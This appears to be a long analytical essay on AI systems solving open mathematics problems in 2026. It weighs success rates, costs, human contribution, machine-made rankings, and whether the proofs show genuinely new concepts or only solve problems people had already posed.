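A list of successes does not show how often AI fails. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this as a reason to use a fixed set of problems, which lets readers compare the number solved with the total number of problems. The table gives the totals that developers have disclosed.

| Attempt | Problems tried | New solutions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
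| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The last row slightly overstates OpenAI's success rate, because not all 372 results are full solutions. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI says that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. The rates are also hard to compare because the sets of problems differ. DeepMind's two rows cover Erdős problems, many of them minor, while OpenAI's 4,000 were supposed to be major. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%.

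Binder's count already accounts for these failures because it measures the share of a ranked list that AI resolved, and the problems AI failed to resolve are still on the list. The human rate works the same way. Comparing success per attempt is impossible because nobody knows, for example, how many times mathematicians have tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Some solutions may be wrong. Within four days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. At that point nobody had independently confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, although this is easy to check in some cases. For example, the statement about prime numbers takes nine lines and uses Lean's standard definitions. OpenAI warned that some of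 the results without a Lean proof "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026, an index of the release's papers on computer science and related subjects).

Binder's conclusion would hold even with many more errors than this. If a quarter of the 32 solutions failed, 24 would remain, and the rate would still be more than fifty times the human rate.

### Ranking by machine

Counts like these depend on which problems are considered important, and some people have let AI decide. Leech and colleagues note that the October release covers 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). To produce this ranking, language models compare two problems at a time, and a statistical model combines the comparisons. Judgements from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have the most weight, at 1.00 each, while those from two Chinese model families, GLM and DeepSeek, have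 weights of 0.95 and 0.90. ProofAtlas states that the ranking is not an expert consensus.

The danger is that a model may rate a problem as important for the same reason that it can solve it. If its training data cover a problem extensively, it will have learned both the problem's reputation and the methods people have tried. The edition that Leech and colleagues link to also dates from 6 October, the day of the release.

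Binder also used an AI model, but to count how often mathematicians had mentioned each problem. Most of the mentions are years old, so they cannot reflect which problems AI would later solve. But the counts favour problems with a well-known name in fields that publish a lot, and mathematicians may mention a problem often because assuming it is true is useful, whether or not anyone is trying to prove it. Counting mentions is still the better measure for comparing people with machines, because it applies the same rule to both.

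### Who deserves the credit

The human rate before 2026 comes from people working without capable AI, so it is a fixed baseline as defined earlier. The recent rate is harder to interpret because it mixes AI working alone with people using AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

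The human contribution varies from case to case. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Price then gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until the argument seemed to work. He told Quanta that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself.

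By October the prompting mattered much less. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt. Outsiders can check little of this, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Anthropic says that one of its models, with no human input, found the core algorithm for the company's own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Claude seems to have needed more help with the Riemann hypothesis. In an earlier attempt that Anthropic published, an employee who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Alpöge, who is a mathematician, describes guiding the approach to the successful proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The models may also have improved between the two attempts,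 so comparing them does not show how much the guidance helped.

People also contribute by choosing the problem. After OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model in August, other people got two publicly available models to solve one of the ten problems in an ordinary chat window. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concludes that often nobody had asked a model the right question. But unlike a mathematician deciding which problem to spend a year on, anyone who asks after an announcement already knows that a solution exists.

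Earlier mathematicians also deserve some of the credit for OpenAI's solutions. Roman Sauer had a favourite trick, which was to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

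None of this changes the number of problems solved, but it matters if the count is used to measure what machines can do by themselves. The October release is better evidence of that than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What a solution costs

Based on nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates that solving a problem took about $110 of computing on average. Writing the proof in Lean to check it cost about $940, more than eight times as much. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result in the October release cost between $100 and $1,000 to find. Navier–Stokes cost far more, about $2.7 million by Binder's estimate.

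These averages leave out failed attempts. In October OpenAI's model tried about 11 problems for every result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, and each full solution about $1,700 to $17,000.

Binder estimates that a mathematician puts about 0.37 years of full-time work into an average paper. If a year of a mathematician's time costs $100,000, one paper costs $37,000. The human cost of these problems is probably much higher, since Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's last theorem, and the $37,000 also leaves out failed human attempts. AI is therefore cheaper per solution even with its failures included, although the margin is much smaller than it would be at $110. Navier–Stokes cost as much as 27 years of a mathematician's work at the same rate.

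The comparison excludes the cost of training for both humans and machines. Developers spend billions of dollars training their models, but Binder leaves this out because they would spend it anyway for coding and other paid work. This is reasonable when estimating the cost of one more solution, but a funder deciding whether to build such a model for mathematics alone would need to include the cost of training.

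### Running out of problems

The rate of 64 a year cannot continue for long on a list of 100. If AI kept resolving 32% of the remaining problems every six months, it would resolve about 22 in the next six months and 15 in the six months after that, even though its ability had not changed. The number might fall faster, because the remaining problems are ones that AI has already failed to resolve. Binder re-ranks the problems each year, so lower-ranked ones replace those that have been resolved, but mathematicians have written less about the replacements.

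The human rate will probably fall too. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. A comparison made in 2028 could show an even larger advantage for machines only because people had stopped trying. The years before 2026 will therefore remain the best human baseline.

Solving a problem may also slow later progress. The mathematician Tao (2026) argued in September that the Navier–Stokes question has little direct practical importance, since engineers already know how well their simulations work. Mathematicians valued it as a source of new methods, and he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it for that purpose. Binder cites a precedent from before computers, when the study of algebraic invariants died down after David Hilbert solved its main problems.

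The unit distance problem turned out better. Within weeks, people had substantially improved on the AI's result, and four mathematicians, Bloom among them, had used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures. People had to understand the AI's proof before they could do this. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of its proofs yet. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, needed AI's help to read the paper that proved it.

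### Whether mathematicians had run out of ideas

Binder's figures are weak evidence that people had been slowing down. People resolved 54 of the top 100 problems between 1975 and 2025, at most 31 of them in 1992 or later. They therefore resolved at least 23 in the first 17 years, or about 1.4 a year, compared with at most 0.9 a year since. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance. But if the number of mathematicians grew as fast as the overall research workforce, even a steady rate would mean fewer famous problems resolved per mathematician. That would not prove that mathematicians had become less productive overall, because a list of 100 problems covers a shrinking share of a growing subject.

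Many of the AI solutions use methods that mathematicians already had. This counts against the explanation that such a slowdown happened because people had used up what existing methods could do. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture came from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Epoch AI wrote in July that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay from August, similarly divided the results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Since then, Moshkovitz has described the construction behind the Unique Games proof as completely new, so the later results may rely less on known techniques.

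If the methods already existed, people must have missed the solutions for other reasons. Few mathematicians know two distant fields well, and none can spend months on each of 4,000 problems. Most also believed the unit distance conjecture, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample. These explanations fit the burden of knowledge better than the exhaustion of ideas.

But the evidence covers only the problems that AI solved. In October, AI made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, and some of those may need new ideas. The results are also compatible with falling research productivity, because people can take decades to solve a problem even when known methods are enough.

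Mathematics has now had the sudden jump in research effort that economists would need to measure *λ*, the exponent on research effort in the idea production function. But nobody knows how many mathematicians the machines were equivalent to, so *λ* remains unknown.

### Why other sciences may not follow

The mathematician András Juhász notes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that pure mathematics, unlike most sciences, is not experimental. An AI system can therefore go from question to verified answer without anyone building an instrument or recruiting a patient. Most sciences also lack long lists of questions with exact answers. According to METR's note, other scientists usually judge physicists, chemists and biologists on the quality of their work, and where a single number exists, the answers are generally easy to check.

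Cheap checking is not enough by itself, however. METR also looked at two other kinds of discovery in which a computer can test the result:

- **Security flaws.** Reports rose sharply. For OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, they went from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026.
- **Faster or better algorithms.** Seven long-running records showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving at about its usual rate of 50 rating points a year.

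METR suggests several reasons for the difference, including how much people spend on each kind of search and whether companies keep their best algorithms secret. One of the seven records has since changed. It concerns how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. The standard measure is an exponent, which six improvements after 2010 lowered by only 0.0024 in total, to about 2.3713. A paper in the October release lowers it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large.

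The cost of checking still makes a large difference. In October OpenAI's model could fail on more than 3,600 problems without much loss, because each failure used only some computing. Suppose an AI system instead proposed 4,000 explanations for diseases, of which 372 were right, and each one cost $100,000 to test in a laboratory. Testing them all would cost $400 million, or more than $1 million for each correct explanation, however cheaply the AI had produced them.

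## Judging whether machines produce new concepts or only solve set problems

People posed every problem in Binder's ranking and defined the terms used to state it. Kuhn called this kind of problem-solving normal science. The largest human advances changed the questions. After Lavoisier, chemists stopped asking how much phlogiston a substance contained and started asking which elements made it up. Nobody in 1770 could have put the oxygen theory on a list of open problems, because nobody had the concept of oxygen.

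This gives sceptics an objection to the results of 2026. Machines have answered questions that people asked, in terms that people defined. The greatest advances need new terms, which let people ask questions they could not have asked before. Solving many problems therefore does not show that machines could make such an advance. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) goes further and describes current AI systems as "powerful searchers and recombiners within a provided vocabulary", which rarely decide on their own when that vocabulary should grow.

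Mathematicians can say fairly exactly what a new concept adds. A definition never makes a new theorem provable, because anyone can replace the defined term with its definition wherever it occurs. But doing so may make the proof impractically long. If a proof uses twenty definitions, each of which mentions the previous one twice, writing out the last in full takes 2^19, or about 524,000, copies of the first. A good concept is worth having because it shortens many arguments. If a definition takes 200 symbols to state and saves 50 each time it is used, it reduces the total length from the fifth use onward.

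A machine with enough memory might therefore prove a famous theorem with few new concepts, and a correct proof does not show whether it formed any. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) suggests that people's mental limits may even help them form new concepts, because someone who cannot search through millions of steps has to find a better way to see the problem.

### New ideas or more computing power

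Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT, 2023) argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that building AGI takes several major ideas about intelligence, comparable to search or probability, which more computing power does not supply. He argued that the record growth in computing power would bring AGI soon, as some forecasters expected, only if developers also increased every other necessary input, and that the number of people thinking originally about intelligence had grown much less.

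He also thought that a language model's concepts are mostly "in the data". A model can combine them in new ways, but it does not rework them to fit a new situation as a person does. In a later debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he distinguished having an idea from copying one. A child works out what chairs are and then learns the word, while a language model gets both from text. A person can have an idea in this sense even if someone else had it first.

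Demski agreed that the models of the time were weak at truly new tasks, but expected this to change. Models that only imitate human writing can hardly do better than that writing. Developers now also train models on problems with answers a computer can check, which lets the models improve at anything that can be tested. He argued that such a model could eventually work out much of what follows from existing knowledge, and might also find new patterns. In one experiment, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models were only attaching a name to parts they already had.

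Benson-Tilsen's other main argument was that models cannot learn how discovery works from what they read, because mathematicians publish proofs and leave out the false starts. Training on checked answers partly overcomes this, because the model makes its own false starts and learns which attempts succeeded. Demski predicted that a model trained to prove harder and harder theorems would eventually have to invent new abstractions to keep improving.

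The 2026 results are relevant to some of what Benson-Tilsen wrote. The first row of the table is from 2023, and the others are from his later list of things he did not expect AI to do soon.

| What would impress him | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Telling valid proofs from invalid ones in general | Largely achieved, with help from Lean |
| Inventing many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians | A few candidates, but nothing like "many" |
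| Doing insightful science on its own | Some in mathematics and computer science, little elsewhere |
| Matching existing language models with 300 times less training data | The proofs do not bear on this |

In 2023 he also roughly agreed with another commenter's prediction that, within three years, language models would not produce a new concept that was widely adopted in any field. That period ended in July 2026. The prediction probably held, since the best-known AI result by then, the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, used established methods from another field. The October proofs don't count because they came three months after the period ended.

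### Training a model on old text

Genewein and colleagues quote a test that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in 2025. A tester would give an AI system the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it comes up with general relativity, his theory of gravity. Hassabis thought the AI systems of 2025 would clearly fail.

One way to run the test is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, but the result depends heavily on the date. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. In 1907 he had published its starting point, the principle that someone in a small closed box cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration. Training text up to 1914 could include this principle and his unsuccessful attempts at the equations. A model trained on text up to 1900 would have to discover special relativity first.

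Either outcome would be hard to interpret. A model might fail because there is far less old text to train on than modern models use. It might succeed because a scanned book with a modern introduction or the wrong date exposed it to later ideas. The experimenter also knows the answer and can give part of it away in the question, for example by asking about someone falling in a closed box, which was part of Einstein's reasoning.

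Comparing models with humans is also difficult, because thousands of physicists had much the same information as Einstein and did not find the theory. A model that fails might still match nearly all of them. If a developer runs a million copies and one states the right principle, someone or something still has to pick it out from the other answers.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that a more compact summary of the data would not have been enough for discoveries like these, which also required abduction. This is the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for inferring a new case or rule that would explain a surprising result. Classical physics implied that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. In 1900 Max Planck avoided this result by proposing that energy comes in packets, an idea the old theory did not contain.

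Einstein's step was different, because Newton's theory faced no decisive conflict with observation when Einstein began. Zahavy makes this point in *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026), which *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* summarises. Planck's discovery would be a better first test, because the model would at least have measurements that contradicted its physics, and an experimenter could check the model's formula against them.

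### Removing a single concept

Another option is to train a model on modern text with one concept deleted. In 2023 Benson-Tilsen suggested deleting angular momentum, a measure of an object's rotation that stays constant unless something twists the object. The text would still cover momentum and rotation. He said he would be surprised and impressed if the model could then answer questions about angular momentum after seeing some examples.

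Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, later replied that a good reasoning model would probably notice the same quantity recurring across problems. That quantity is position multiplied by momentum using the cross product, which multiplies two directed quantities. Benson-Tilsen conceded that this would not surprise him much and called his own example confused.

Benson-Tilsen had difficulty deciding what to delete. People worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone defined the cross product, so it is unclear whether to delete the cross product as well. The same question arises with Kepler's law of 1609, that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The area swept per unit of time is the planet's angular momentum divided by twice its mass, so the law means that angular momentum stays constant. Keeping the law gives the model much of the concept already,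 but deleting it removes evidence that physicists had. Benson-Tilsen came to think that most concepts are spread through history in this way.

Simpler concepts allow cleaner tests. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* describes an experiment by Zeng and colleagues (2026) with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model could not come up with the concept of zero by itself, but learned it quickly from a few examples. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so this is little evidence about what they can do. *Beyond Fixed Representations* describes a similar, hypothetical test of whether a model with no mathematical training would form the concept of number after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people.

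### Teaching a machine's concepts to experts

Researchers can also look for new concepts inside a machine. Schut and colleagues did this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it passed two checks:

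- **It was teachable.** A weaker version of AlphaZero learned to choose better moves in new positions after training on examples of the pattern.
- **It was new.** The pattern fitted AlphaZero's own games better than it fitted games between people.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) explains that earlier researchers had looked in chess programs for concepts people already had, such as king safety.

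The study is good evidence that a machine can form useful concepts that experts lack. It is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned them, because it had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The concepts are also narrow. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AlphaZero learned some new structure but doubts that it could represent most interesting mathematical concepts.

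### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues use the name "abstraction barrier" for the hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human writing cannot get beyond human concepts. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, because someone who experiences the world has to connect symbols to it.

They illustrate this by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, gravitation or electromagnetism. That is surely right, but no person of the time could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries after Newton's *Principia*, and many new instruments and experiments, so the example compares one model with the combined work of generations of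 physicists.

AlphaZero is a counterexample to the broadest version of the claim, since it formed new concepts from the rules of chess alone. But those rules also determine exactly who has won. A new concept in physics or biology has to be tested against the real world, and Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments limit how fast anyone can do this. Pure mathematics is closer to chess because a proof checker can verify results, so the barrier to machines forming new concepts, if it exists, should be weakest there.

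Genewein and colleagues also use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity:

- **Combinational** creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds something new within an existing framework, such as a surprising move in Go.
- **Transformative** creativity makes a new framework, as the founders of quantum theory did.

They think that AI's achievements so far, including its proofs, are mainly combinational and exploratory.

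### What mathematicians found in the proofs

Mathematicians who have looked at the proofs disagree about how new the ideas are. Moshkovitz saw much that was new in the Unique Games proof. Researchers in her field often encode a possible solution as a long string of symbols, so that checking a few symbols reveals whether the solution is close to correct. In messages that Aaronson published, she wrote that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, instead of the familiar long code or short code. She still suspects that a more natural code would also work. If so, the theorem could be proved without the concept the machine invented.

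Opinions also differ about the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in counting primes to roughly *x*^(7/8). The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the full Riemann hypothesis. But Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on its originality. The paper containing the proof proves a new sieve, a tool for filtering sets of numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A result can surprise mathematicians even if the ideas in its proof are modest.

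Praise for a result is weak evidence that it contains new concepts. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that one of the October proofs would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. He was praising the quality of the work, and mathematicians can win the medal for using known methods brilliantly.

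In other cases, mathematicians recognised their own work. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that players who share quantum entanglement become less likely to win every round the more times they repeat a certain kind of game. He left open whether this chance falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped and goes further using techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew collectively. Roman Sauer's favourite trick appears in two of the October solutions, but he called those solutions "deeply creative".

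Sometimes the machine contributed by avoiding an obstacle. One October paper concerns whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had answered the question for whole numbers in 1970. They hoped to extend the answer using a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues report that the new proof, which shows that no such algorithm exists, does not use such a formula. The proof depends on two other results from the release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

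Most of these judgements came within days. Proofs and Prompts collected its reactions on 8 and 9 October, and one contributor, Henry Wilton, had not yet studied any of the proofs in his field in detail, which he expected to take months. Human experts had, however, worked through the quasi-Riemann proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

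### Known parts in new arrangements

A proof built from known parts can still be original, because human scientific revolutions also reused known parts. Lavoisier's system relied on a gas that Priestley had isolated. General relativity drew on special relativity, on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854, and on the fact, known since Galileo, that heavy and light bodies fall alike. Raemon, commenting on Benson-Tilsen's post, argued that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very clever people search faster and start with better building blocks. Benson-Tilsen replied that comparing people with one another misses the most impressive part, which is how every child builds an understanding of the world.

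It is more useful to ask how much of the existing system of concepts had to change, which Thagard's grades measure. A new sieve or code adds a concept to mathematics. Lavoisier both added concepts to chemistry and reorganised the existing ones. Neither Moshkovitz nor Leech and colleagues describe a reorganisation of that kind in the October proofs. This may be partly because OpenAI asked its model to solve stated problems, and a paper that replaced a problem's concepts with better ones might not have counted as a solution.

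Mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be, as Nicholas Williams points out in his reaction for Proofs and Prompts. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, and crediting people for what remains, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it or creating a concept. The share credited to people would therefore shrink as the tools improve.

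A developer could use the same kind of subtraction to test a machine. The developer could ask a model for new definitions and conjectures, discard any that already exist in the literature, and count how many of the rest mathematicians use in later papers. The model's proposals should be mixed with proposals from people, without revealing the source of each, since mathematicians might favour or avoid a machine's ideas. The test would take years, because a useful concept can go unnoticed for a long time.

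### Results that nobody understands

Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the first version of the Riemann proof had 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to read it, and a little over five weeks to read the later version, which had 76,000 lines. Even someone who had checked every line might not understand why the theorem is true.

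Whether such a proof adds to human progress depends on what progress is. The proof solves a problem, so it counts as progress on Laudan's account if people set the machine's part aside. It also counts as progress on Bird's account, because Lean gives people good grounds for believing the theorem. Since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to show that four colours are enough for any map, mathematicians have accepted proofs that they cannot check by hand. The gain is smaller by Dellsén's standard, because people can predict more reliably how the primes are spread but cannot yet explain it.

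People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Mathematicians had shown that many other statements follow from the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized version, and those statements are now established. One is about a test for prime numbers that checks a number *n* against a series of trial values. If the generalized hypothesis holds, the answer is certain once the test has used every trial value up to 2 × (ln *n*)², which is about 106,000 values for a 100-digit number. The practical gain is small, because testing a few random values is much faster and almost never wrong.

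In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson argues that the larger benefits of the October results depend on understanding them. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all of them, they could do many new things with those ideas, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to let AI do the understanding and applying too. In that case technology could still advance, but machines would make much of the intellectual progress behind it.

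Some of the proofs may not stay obscure for long. On 5 November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, carried the headline "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs". Moshkovitz found the Unique Games proof hard to read but thought there was a lot to learn from it. A machine's proof can therefore contribute to human understanding some time after it adds to the count of solved problems.

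The mathematician Antonio Auffinger thinks that AI could lead people to new questions as well. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest essay on Terence Tao's blog, Auffinger (2026) writes that the purpose of mathematics is still "to ask questions and to understand". He worries that mathematicians will stop sharing unfinished ideas if anyone with an AI system can quickly turn them into proofs. But he sees an opportunity in biology, where researchers often have questions that need new mathematics. The study of knots helped explain how enzymes untangle DNA, and attempts to understand how gene frequencies drift led to new kinds of random process. Biological questions that nobody has yet put in mathematical terms would also test machines better than a list of conjectures, because a machine would have to choose the terms itself.
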